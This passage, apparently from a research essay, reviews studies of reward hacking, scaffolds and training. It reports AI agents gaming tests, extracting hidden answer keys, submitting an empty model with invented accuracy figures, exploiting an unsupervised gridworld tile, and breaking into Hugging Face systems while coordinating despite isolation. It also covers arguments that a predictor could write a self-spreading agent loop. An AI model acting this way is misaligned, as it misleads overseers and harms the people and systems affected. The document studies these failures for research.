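$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,(1-\varepsilon)^{n+1}$$

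Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{n(n+1)} = -\ln(1-\varepsilon) \approx \varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

If a developer improves the checker until only one output in 10,000 can fool it, the threshold rises from about 10 draws to about 100. In this example, a checker that is 100 times harder to fool allows only 10 times as many draws, although average quality at the peak improves from 0.81 to 0.98.

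In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the decline on real questions. They drew up to 512 responses per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and had a reward model choose one. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at 512 draws. On the difficult reasoning tasks in BigBench-Hard, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent.

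Their explanation is that a reward model is reasonably accurate on typical responses but not on unusual ones, and that sampling more responses makes the winning one more unusual. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues, similarly finds that many reward models do worse when the subject, difficulty or format differs from their training data.

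### Wrong unit tests

Unit tests can be wrong too, though they seem more trustworthy than a reward model. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each of 184 programming problems. In the price function example, one test would expect "$80" to become 1250 and another would expect "$1,250.00" to become 80. The other tests stayed correct. The model wrote a program, received one failing test, and revised the program, up to eight times. A separate set of correct tests, hidden from the model, measured whether the programs actually worked.

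All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse as the rounds went on. Most had their largest drop at the first revision, when they changed a program to fit a wrong test, and didn't recover. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse over the eight rounds, whereas it kept improving on similar problems with correct tests.

The researchers sorted the faulty changes into three main types:

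- Hard coding adds a special case for the test, such as a line that returns 1250 whenever the text is "$80".
- Logic overfitting bends the program's general rules until they fit the wrong test.
- Semantic drift abandons the stated problem and solves a different one.

For most models, semantic drift was the most common type of error, at 40 to 70 percent of the total. Hard coding was usually rare. GPT-5 sorted the errors, and it agreed with the researchers on 47 of the 50 examples they had labelled by hand.

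GPT-5 often reversed a bad change in the next round, once a correct test appeared, and its 879 faulty changes came from only 30 problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often built further changes on a mistake, so its 698 faulty changes came from 57 problems.

It's debatable whether all of this counts as reward hacking. A programmer whose code fails a test may reasonably conclude that they misunderstood the problem, and the models could respond only by submitting code. But the input still contained the problem statement and, often, a program that satisfied it. The user would have been better off if the loop had stopped before the first revision.

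### Shortcuts in the data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on tasks where an honest solution usually existed but a shortcut scored better. The agents built prediction models from tables of numbers. Their instructions were to get the best score on a public test set and to keep experimenting until their time ran out. A hidden test set, where the shortcut was useless, then showed whether the gains were real.

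In one task, many rows came from the same source, such as one user or device. Each source *e* had its own offset, *b*ₑ, unrelated to the 50 measured features *x*:

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

An honest model can learn the first term. An agent can score higher on the public test by averaging each source's *y* values in the training data, which also captures the offset. The hidden set contains only new sources, so this lookup doesn't help there. In a second task, public test rows had near-copies in the training data, so an agent could copy their answers. In a third, the answers were coin flips, so no real gain over 50 percent was possible.

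Each agent was run 180 times, ten times for each combination of three tasks, three data set sizes and two prompt versions. Two model judges classified 57.1 percent of the runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5, which recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs, to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. By task, it was 82.5 percent for shared sources, 72.5 percent for near-copies and 16.3 percent for coin flips. A third judge, from a different model family than any of the agents, gave a similar overall rate of 59.5 percent.

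Whether some of these cases count as hacking depends on what the user meant. A company that will always predict for the same customers should use each customer's history, and the basic instructions didn't mention new customers. The judges also counted a submission as hacking if it used the shortcut through ordinary optimisation rather than deliberately.

The second version of the prompt removes much of this doubt, because it included a validity rule that warned against leakage, duplicates, overlapping sources and other shortcuts. The hacking rate fell only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the change, dropping 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked 8.3 points more often under the rule. The 54 percent is better evidence of a real problem than the overall figure, because these agents had a written warning about the shortcut they used.

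### Cheating in a measurement of ability

Reward hacking also makes it harder to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR ran its software tasks in a ReAct scaffold and detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested that way.

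METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
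|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate lies beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also believes that the wording of the tasks and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often the same model cheats.

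### Does it help that the model knows what the user meant?

One objection is that a language model, unlike a blind search, has learned from human writing what people usually mean by a request, and its input contains the request as well as the score. The model should therefore be able to recognise a loophole and not exploit it.

Experiments give some support to the idea that models can identify the intended goal. In BaitBench, 42.9 percent of the judgments found no reward hacking, and the same agent often took a shortcut in one run but not in another of the same kind. Gallego's work is more direct evidence. He gave five models a rubric for a creative writing task, with a hidden flaw that would give a perfect score to any text containing a certain irrelevant word. On average, 59 percent of the first responses contained the word. Each model then explained why its response was good under the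 rubric, rewrote the rubric, and wrote a new response. Only 3.2 percent of the new responses contained the word, so the models could usually tell which part of the rubric didn't belong.

But knowing the intent often didn't stop agents from taking a shortcut. Prasad and colleagues had another model read the BaitBench runs that both judges had classified as hacking. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in 88 to 100 percent of these runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned the shortcut's validity in 34.7 percent of its hacking runs and submitted the solution anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9 percent of its hacking runs. METR's examples also suggest ability more than confusion, since finding the hidden answer key requires knowing that there is one.

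The COBALT tests suggest that a model can abandon even a correct understanding of the problem. The models often began with a program that solved the stated problem, then gave up that interpretation because a test contradicted it. Each new error message made another interpretation more likely.

The objection also applies only to the model's own proposals. A model that follows the user's intent in 999 responses out of 1,000 will produce a few exploits in several thousand responses, and a flawed checker will pick one of them. Understanding the user's intent makes exploits rarer, which raises the hacking threshold but doesn't remove it.

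### What the remedies achieved

Telling the model not to cheat had a small effect. The validity rule in BaitBench cut hacking by about six percentage points. Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it, but the hacking rate was practically the same with this step (56.3 percent) as without it (55.6 percent). In Gallego's writing tasks, telling the model not to exploit the rubric reduced its use of the trap word from 59 to about 42 percent on average.

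Correcting the measure worked much better when the flaw was visible. Gallego's method of rewriting the rubric removed over 90 percent of the hacking in the writing tasks, and the quality of the texts stayed the same or improved. In a small test with coding agents, the configuration files contained a planted note about a benchmark that supposedly checked whether every text ended with a question. The agents followed the note in 69 percent of runs before the correction and in none after it. But in both cases the flaw was a sentence in the model's input that looked much like an instruction from the user. It isn't clear that the method would help with a wrong unit test or an error in a reward model's weights.

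Chen and colleagues instead trained models on examples with wrong tests. This reduced the number of faulty changes from 855 to 85 in a version of Qwen3 8B. The count had been 229 before ordinary reinforcement learning. Hard coding fell from 435 cases to 15, and semantic drift from 249 to 64. After eight revisions, the retrained model solved 50.5 percent of the problems with wrong tests, compared with 41.4 percent without this training. It did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of coding problems, apparently because it had become more reluctant to act on correct feedback.

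For best-of-*n*, the main choices are to stop drawing earlier or to penalise unusual responses. Yu and colleagues built a penalty from a second network, which they trained to predict the reward model's internal values on ordinary responses to GSM8K questions. It predicts poorly on unusual responses, so its error measures how unusual a response is. The scaffold then selects by

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{reward model's score} - \lambda \times \text{prediction error}$$

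where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. They compared this with the plain reward model and with choosing the response that had the smallest prediction error, which ignores the reward model's score altogether. MATH-500 is a set of 500 harder mathematics problems.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 512 draws | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model, stopped at its best number of draws | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
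| Reward model with penalty, 512 draws | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone, 512 draws | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

Stopping early, at the best point, recovered between 3 and 16 percentage points of accuracy. Adding the penalty to the reward model beat early stopping only on GSM8K, the set whose questions the researchers had used to train the second network. On the other two sets, the penalty alone worked better than the penalty combined with the reward model's score.

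The figures for early stopping are optimistic, because Yu and colleagues found the best number of draws by checking the answers. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm for locating the threshold, HedgeTune, likewise needs a sample of outputs whose true quality is known. It can tune the number of draws, or a softer rule that picks each candidate *i* with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

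where *s*ᵢ is the candidate's score. Here *λ* controls how strongly the score counts. At zero the choice is random, and at very large values it becomes ordinary best-of-*n*. A developer who can't measure true quality on any sample has no way to know where the threshold is.

Penalties can also suppress good outputs, because those can be unusual too. AlphaEvolve is designed to find objects that a model would rarely produce, and a strong penalty would push it back toward typical ones. Stricter checking is a better remedy for such searches, such as the formal proof that confirmed AlphaEvolve's Kakeya construction.

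## How much of today's goal pursuit comes from the loop and how much from training?

Almost all the agents that took shortcuts in the reward hacking experiments ran on post-trained models inside a loop, so the shortcuts could have come from the training, the loop or both. Researchers can separate the two causes by holding one fixed and changing the other. Several groups did this in 2026, though almost never with a base model.

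### From prompted loops to trained agents

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, divides the history of agent building into four phases. Developers first improved the wording of prompts, then worked on what information to put in the context, and then began to design the scaffold as a whole. In the latest phase, they train the model itself to plan, use tools, check its work and recover from errors by having it act in interactive environments. All four approaches remain in use.

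ReAct and AutoGPT belong to the earlier phases, because their developers wrote prompts and code around a model and left its weights unchanged. In the latest phase, a developer runs the model in a loop during training and changes its weights according to how the runs turn out. The full record of one run is a trajectory. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works in four steps:

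1. The training program starts several runs of the same task, and the scaffold carries each one to its end.
2. A scoring program gives each finished run *i* a reward, *R*ᵢ.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation.
4. It shifts the weights *θ* to make the tokens the model wrote in better-than-average runs more probable, and those in worse-than-average runs less probable.

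In symbols, leaving out some safeguards:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}, \qquad \Delta\theta \propto \sum_i A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{token}_{i,t} \mid \text{all earlier text in run } i)$$

Suppose four runs of the price function task earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The successful run gets a weight of +1.73, and each failed run gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the successful run, including the command that ran the tests and any wasted steps.

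In reinforcement learning, unlike in pretraining, the effects of the model's text determine the direction of every update. The trained model still assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, but those probabilities are no longer just estimates of word frequency. When a base model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, that number estimates how often the word follows the preceding phrase in written text. After reinforcement learning, a probability of 0.44 for a command also depends on how well runs containing such commands scored, so it need not match a frequency in any text.

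A simplified case makes the connection with retry loops exact. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training maximises the average reward minus *β* times the KL divergence from the starting model, the best possible distribution over single responses *y* is

$$p_{\text{trained}}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, training multiplies the odds of passing by *e* to the power 1/*β*. At *β* = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, so a model that used to pass once in 100 attempts now passes 99.6 percent of the time. As *β* approaches zero, the result is the same distribution that a loop produces if it retries until the test passes.

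Training can therefore move the effect of a retry loop into the weights, so that it shows in a single attempt. Someone who sees only the finished work can't tell whether the loop or training produced it. In the simplified case, training also keeps the loop's weakness, because it makes fakes that pass the test more likely by the same factor as honest solutions. Real training departs from the formula because it can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the sampled runs.

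### The same model in different scaffolds

If the scaffold supplied most of an agent's goal pursuit, we would expect the same model to behave very differently in different scaffolds. Guo and colleagues collected results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair problems from real Python projects, checked by hidden tests. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in its lowest- and highest-scoring scaffolds, excluding scores that developers reported for their own closed scaffolds.

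| Model | Lowest | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2 (SWE-agent) | 38.8 (Agentless) | 15.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 (mini-SWE-agent) | 63.2 (SWE-agent with extra tools) | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9 (mini-SWE-agent) | 72.4 (SWE-agent with extra tools) | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6 (mini-SWE-agent) | 73.2 (SWE-agent with extra tools) | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8 (mini-SWE-agent) | 77.6 (OpenHands) | 0.8 |

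GPT-4o got its best result with Agentless, a scaffold that has no agent loop and follows a fixed sequence of locating the fault, writing a repair and checking it. GPT-4o solved far fewer problems in SWE-agent, where it chose its own actions. Newer models do well when the scaffold leaves the choices to them. The scaffold mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python and leaves most decisions to the model, and its score rose from 52.8 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8 percent with Opus 4.5.

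It is tempting to conclude that training has taken over work the scaffold used to do, but the table is weak evidence for that. Opus 4.5 ran with extended reasoning in mini-SWE-agent. With a medium setting it solved 74.4 percent, which would widen the gap to 3.2 points. The rows also compare different numbers of scaffolds, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is older than any Claude model in the table, scored between 49.0 and 53.6 percent in five of them. (A sixth score of 33.6 percent dates from June 2024, before the October version of the model.)

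On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the scaffold still seemed to matter a lot. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, and the median gap between a model's best and worst score was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 58.0 percent in Claude Code to 76.4 percent in Meta-Harness. The scores come from public leaderboard entries, which may differ in prompts, versions and budgets.

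Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use gaps like these to argue, in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, that on long tasks the scaffold often affects performance more than the choice among models of similar ability. In one of their examples, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the same scaffold on SWE-bench Pro, a related coding benchmark, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved to Claude Code.

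### Scaffold differences and rerun noise

Most of these comparisons ran each combination of model and scaffold once. An agent samples its output at random, so rerunning the same combination also gives different results. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeated runs with nothing changed as a baseline.

Rerunning the same model in the same scaffold changed the outcome on a median of 13 percent of the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified. Switching the scaffold also changed 13 percent, and switching the model changed 26 percent. The files edited overlapped almost as much between runs with different scaffolds as between runs with the same scaffold, but less between runs with different models. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 problems in three runs of Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38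 in OpenCode.

Larger samples gave similar results on average. Across four models and about 445 easier problems, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90 percent interval from −0.9 to +1.2. In another test, Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, and Claude Opus 5's score changed by at most one problem.

The scaffold did have some real effects, but they depended on the model. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, apparently because OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue when a response hits the length limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest problems.

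The study shows that three well-made scaffolds are largely interchangeable for coding. All three run the same basic loop, so comparing them can't measure how much the loop contributes.

A comparison with no scaffold would come closer. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, Guo and colleagues list success rates of 13.1 percent for GPT-4o in a model-only baseline and 54.6 percent in a scaffold called WebOperator. The figures come from separate reports with different prompts and search budgets, but a 41-point gap is unlikely to be mostly noise.

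*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. On 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, which of two leading models did better depended on the scaffold. The table shows how many tasks each model completed in four scaffolds.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
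| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |

Each task counts once, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be chance. The 17-task difference between Claude's results in OpenHands and PI is much harder to explain by chance. If Liu and Han's rate of 13 percent applied here, a rerun would change about eight outcomes, and most of those changes would cancel out.

Li and colleagues also read the records of ten matched pairs of runs and found 192 moments when something went wrong and the agent had to react. In 180 of them, the model started the response without prompting from the scaffold. Most often it diagnosed the fault or made a targeted repair, which worked in 116 of 133 cases. The scaffold mattered because it determined whether the failure came back as usable text and whether the run could continue. PI's command line has no default time limit, so a stuck command could block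 a run without returning a message. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most commands and did well with PI. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical errors, which ended 48 runs in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 kept sending the same faulty edit command.

So in current agents, most of the persistence comes from the model. That doesn't prove that it comes from post-training, because a base model can also continue a record of a failed repair with a different repair. These studies used only post-trained models, so they can't show whether post-training made the difference.

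Some evidence suggests that how much training helps depends on the scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while models without that extra training varied far less between scaffolds. Li and colleagues cite Polar, a system that applies reinforcement learning to a model inside existing scaffolds. The same model gained 22.6 points with Codex and only 0.6 with Qwen Code, the scaffold made by the model's developer. The developer may already have trained the model for Qwen Code, which would leave little to gain.

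### The same loop with different training

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, kept the loop fixed and compared two models that DeepSeek built from the same pretrained network. DeepSeek-V3 went mainly through instruction tuning, while R1-Zero skipped that stage and went straight to reinforcement learning. Both worked in a plain agent loop with a command line, Python and a 15-minute limit per task. Their instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring.

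The tasks included cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding files from fragments. Each had an honest solution, but the working folder also contained shortcuts, such as the script that checked the answers. Thaman used fixed rules to detect shortcut use in the record of each run, and a manual check agreed with 94 percent of the flagged cases.

V3 took a shortcut in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent, with a similar gap in all four groups of tasks. In one run, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a prediction model. It read the checking script, noticed that the script never loaded the model file, and submitted an empty one along with invented accuracy figures. In its written reasoning, it called this a sensible way to meet the deadline.

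V3 isn't a base model, so the comparison doesn't show what reinforcement learning adds to a pure predictor. R1-Zero had reinforcement learning but also lacked V3's instruction tuning, so V3's low rate might partly reflect habits it learned from examples of good responses. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational.

The exact percentages also need checking. The paper describes ten instances of six steps for each group of tasks, or 60 scored steps, so the lowest possible rate above zero would be about 1.7 percent. Its reported rates for V3 in the four groups are lower, between 0.4 and 0.8 percent. They may come from an average that the paper doesn't explain, but a replication should settle the size of the gap before anyone relies on it.

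Thaman found the same pattern at other companies, where models that rely more heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning took more shortcuts. The shortcut rate was 0.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 11.8 percent for o3. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also trained with reinforcement learning, and neither took a shortcut on the standard tasks. On harder versions, which had the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly, their rates were 1.8 and 1.2 percent. So what the developer rewards and what else the training includes seem to matter at least as much as whether the developer uses reinforcement learning.

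Changing the surroundings also had a large effect. When Thaman protected the checking files, removed stray information from the folder and made the checks stricter, the average shortcut rate across all 13 models fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the share of tasks they completed hardly changed. The weights were the same in both conditions, so whether a model acts on even a strongly trained tendency to take shortcuts depends on its surroundings.

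### Before and after reinforcement learning

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) observed the change during training. They converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017, into text. At each step, the model received the grid and its latest moves and chose to go up, down, left or right. Each puzzle had an observed reward, used for training, and a hidden score that measured what its designers wanted.

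In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track. It earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can collect the same reward by stepping on and off a single tile. In Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a tile that brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always counts crossing it as a violation. The researchers trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 with GRPO. The two largest, with 7 billion and 14 billion weights, scored approximately as follows, with the hidden score after the slash.

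| Model and puzzle | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, Boat Race | −24 / −23 | 22 / 0 |
| 14B, Boat Race | −35 / −29 | 22 / 0 |
| 7B, Absent Supervisor | −50 / −56 | 25 / 10 (two of three runs) |
| 14B, Absent Supervisor | −63 / −63 | 40 / 25 |

Before training, all the models did badly on both observed reward and hidden score. Afterwards, their observed reward was far above their hidden score. In Boat Race, the models had learned to move back and forth over one arrow tile. The loop and the prompt were the same before and after training, so the new behaviour must come from the changed weights.

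Training also improved the hidden scores, since the untrained models had wandered around or made mistakes that lowered those scores. The trained models were more capable, but they used more of that capability to raise the observed reward than to achieve the intended outcome. Çağatan and Zhao stopped the 14B runs before they had fully settled, so their final scores could differ.

The researchers attribute the result to a failure of exploration. The models interpreted the grid well enough to find an easy source of reward almost at once. GRPO then reinforced this strategy because it scored higher than the less consistent runs in the same group. No sampled run completed a lap, so training could not reinforce one. Giving credit to individual steps, encouraging exploration in the prompt and showing the models more of their past moves did not change this.

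Çağatan and Zhao also started from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 rather than base models, because small pretrained-only models often produced invalid moves. A score near the minimum is weak evidence that a model has no tendency to pursue a proxy, because a model that can barely play the game can't show one.

Larger models sometimes showed a gap between observed reward and hidden score without any training on these puzzles. In Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini earned an observed reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4. Its developer had trained it extensively on other tasks, so this result doesn't separate the effect of the loop from that of training. The prompt also left out the objective and the reward rules, so it's hard to say that the model was pursuing a reward at all. It may have taken the shortest route to what looked like the goal.

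Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct that its objective in Boat Race was to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, with no change to the weights. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a version trained to reason at length, scored 48.4 without being told the objective.

### From single answers to behaviour in a loop

A researcher could try to find out what training put into the weights by questioning a model without a scaffold, for example by asking whether it would exploit a faulty test. This assumes that a model's responses to descriptions of situations carry over to what it does in real situations when a scaffold gives it tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) call this assumption scaffold-generalization in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*.

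They identify four differences that make this doubtful:

- A questionnaire gives the model a short description that states the important facts. An agent may have to piece those facts together from emails, files and chat messages that are mostly about other things.
- A questionnaire usually offers a few fixed answers, while an agent builds its own sequence of actions from basic commands.
- A questionnaire ends after one response. An agent's earlier actions change its later inputs.
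- A scaffold can add memory and prompts for planning, which change the computation that leads to each action.

One example is a model that might copy itself to avoid replacement. In the questionnaire version, the model reads about the planned replacement and its opportunity to copy itself, then is asked for a yes or no. In the agent version, the replacement is mentioned in one email among others about lunch plans, a fire safety policy and office gossip, and nobody asks about copying.

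Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite several studies in which models that usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carried out the same requests when they had tools. In another study, standard preference training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest that most alignment training uses short exchanges, so it may have the same weakness as the questionnaires. They acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary and that whether scaffold-generalization holds is an open empirical question.

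Some of the evidence concerns ability more than values. One scaffold raised a model's success rate at a number game from about 7 to 74 percent, but that doesn't show that the scaffold changed what the model would do when tempted to cheat. The refusal studies are more relevant because they hold the request fixed. If a model's answers to questions only partly predict what it does in a loop, researchers can't measure training's share with questions alone. They have to run the trained model in a loop, and the loop also affects the result.

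### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They had exchanged messages beforehand, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. According to METR, their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

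One explanation is training, since a model rewarded for high scores across many tasks may investigate the scoring program. R1-Zero's habit of reading the checking script is a small example of this behaviour.

But the setup could produce an attack too, even from a model with only a slight tendency to attempt one. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack, the chance that at least one agent would do so would be 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 percent. That agent's messages to the others would then have become part of their inputs and could have made joining in a likely continuation.

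Both explanations fit what happened, and they can both be true at once. An incident has no control group, so to measure how much each contributed, investigators would need to run the same evaluation with differently trained models, and the same models with different scoring and communication setups.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Zhang and colleagues recommend testing every model in every scaffold and then dividing the variation in scores into three parts. The same method works for versions of a model that share one pretrained network but differ in training. If *B* is the result for training version *M* and scaffold *H*, and the design gives each combination equal weight, then

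$$\mathrm{Var}(B) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_M\big[\mathbb{E}_H[B]\big]}_{\text{training}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_H\big[\mathbb{E}_M[B]\big]}_{\text{loop}} + \text{interaction}$$

The last part is the variation that remains when the effect of the loop depends on the training. Suppose, with invented figures, that an experiment found these rates of shortcuts:

| | Single attempt | Retry loop |
|---|---|---|
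| Base model | 1% | 4% |
| Trained model | 5% | 20% |

Training accounts for 46 percent of the variation, the loop for 37 percent and their interaction for 17 percent. But the loop adds 3 percentage points to the base model and 15 to the trained one. If the interaction is large, there is no single answer to how much comes from each.

Researchers could compare the effects of the loop and of training by running the base model OLMo 3 7B and its three post-trained versions in four settings: a single call, a plain agent loop, an agent loop that restarts until a test passes, and best-of-*n*. Each task should allow both an honest solution and a shortcut, with a hidden test to tell them apart.

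Every version would need the same prompt, including the solved examples that a base model requires. The scaffold could prevent invalid actions by restricting sampling to permitted commands, which in a gridworld are the four words for the directions. This would remove the obstacle that led Çağatan and Zhao to avoid base models.

The experiment would need about 430 independent runs of each combination, or roughly 6,900 for all 16, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the shortcut rate from 5 to 10 percent. Short tasks and a model of this size would keep the cost manageable.

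The researchers could then change the objective in the prompt and the success test separately, as in the earlier thought experiment. If the base model's behaviour followed both changes, and its shortcut rate rose as steeply as the trained versions' did with each stronger loop, the loop would explain most of the effect. If a trained version kept looking for the scoring program when the prompt mentioned no score and the scaffold made only one attempt, that tendency would be in its weights. The tasks must be easy enough for the base model to solve some of them, or its results will be at the floor, as the untrained models' were in the gridworlds.

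## Can a predictor write its own loop?

Engineers designed most of the loops described so far. One argument in AI safety holds that a predictor asked for a very good answer can write the loop itself. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) makes this argument through a story about paperclips.

### The paperclip script

The model in the story is a network pretrained on text and lightly tuned to give good answers. Its intuition is better than any human's, but it has several limits that should make it safe. It has no goals. It has no memory between calls, so it can't plan beyond what a person could think through in about ten seconds, and its ideas don't build up over time. It also has no information about the date, its user or the computer it runs on.

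The user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program. In simplified form, it does this:

```
ideas = model("List ways to get the most paperclips by tomorrow")
for each idea in ideas:
    program = model("Write code that carries out this idea: " + idea)
    run(program)
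```

Every prompt in the script also explains how to query the model again. Veedrac argues that a model could write this without any hidden wish to become an agent. It only has to represent that language models can turn ideas into simple programs, and that trying many ideas is a good way to get paperclips. The user's prompt begins by describing a conversation with a language model, which leads the model to suggest using one. The model has to guess the name of the command for this.

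Veedrac calls the script an agent because it has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it. It barely qualifies by the tests applied earlier to the price function loop. It doesn't return results to the model or check whether any paperclips are on the way, so it wouldn't place another order if a shop cancelled one. It stops when the list runs out. The printed version also misspells a variable, so it would prompt the model for code to carry out a blank idea.

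In the story, the user decides not to run the script, but Veedrac considers three things that could happen if someone did. It might crash, or it might place a lot of orders and get some paperclips. In the third scenario, one call to the model produces the suggestion that the calls should coordinate, and the next produces a new version of the script that passes on the remaining time. Later versions add error handling, spread to other machines, store their results in a database and shut down less organised copies. The model's weights never change. All the improvement happens in the programs and prompts around it, which by then form a loop with feedback, memory and selection that nobody designed.

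Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from optimality, meaning how close an answer is to the best possible one, and that agents are just an effective tool that tends to appear in very good answers. Forbidding the model to call itself wouldn't help, because it could recommend a script that calls a different model. Asking only for advice on running a factory wouldn't help either, because very good advice could include technology that is deadly if misused.

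### The planner as a resource

Stuart Armstrong reached a similar conclusion in an older essay, *Tools want to become agents*, about tool AI, a system that only gives answers for people to act on. Suppose someone asks such a system for the best plan to achieve a goal with the money, energy and influence they have. Their resources include the AI itself, which may be the most capable thing they own. Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This step might not be explicit in the plan, which could instead lead people to consult the AI so often, and follow its advice so closely, that they end up carrying out its decisions.

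"Almost any goal" is too strong. If someone needs a box of paperclips by tomorrow, ordering one is cheaper and more reliable than building an agent. An agent is more useful when the plan depends on facts that emerge only along the way, as when the tests for the price function expected whole cents. Many valuable tasks are like this, so a weaker version of Armstrong's claim is reasonable. The best plan for a long, uncertain task often includes something that reacts to results, and an AI may be well suited to that.

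One commenter objected that a tool told to do something and then stop would be disobeying if it created an agent that carried on. Armstrong replied that the tool can stop after suggesting a plan, and the plan can still describe an agent. A user could ask for a plan with little lasting effect, but Armstrong thinks this won't help much until someone works out how to specify "little lasting effect".

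Armstrong also calls the tool "motivated" to become an agent, which doesn't follow from his argument. If becoming an agent is the best plan, a thorough search for the best plan will find it, whether or not the system wants anything. So the argument applies only to systems that search for the best plan.

### The best answer or a typical one

Pretraining makes a base model likely to give common answers, such as buying paperclips online. The model doesn't search for the best plan. Asking for a better way changes the input, but the model still gives whatever usually follows such a request in a conversation with a smart, helpful assistant.

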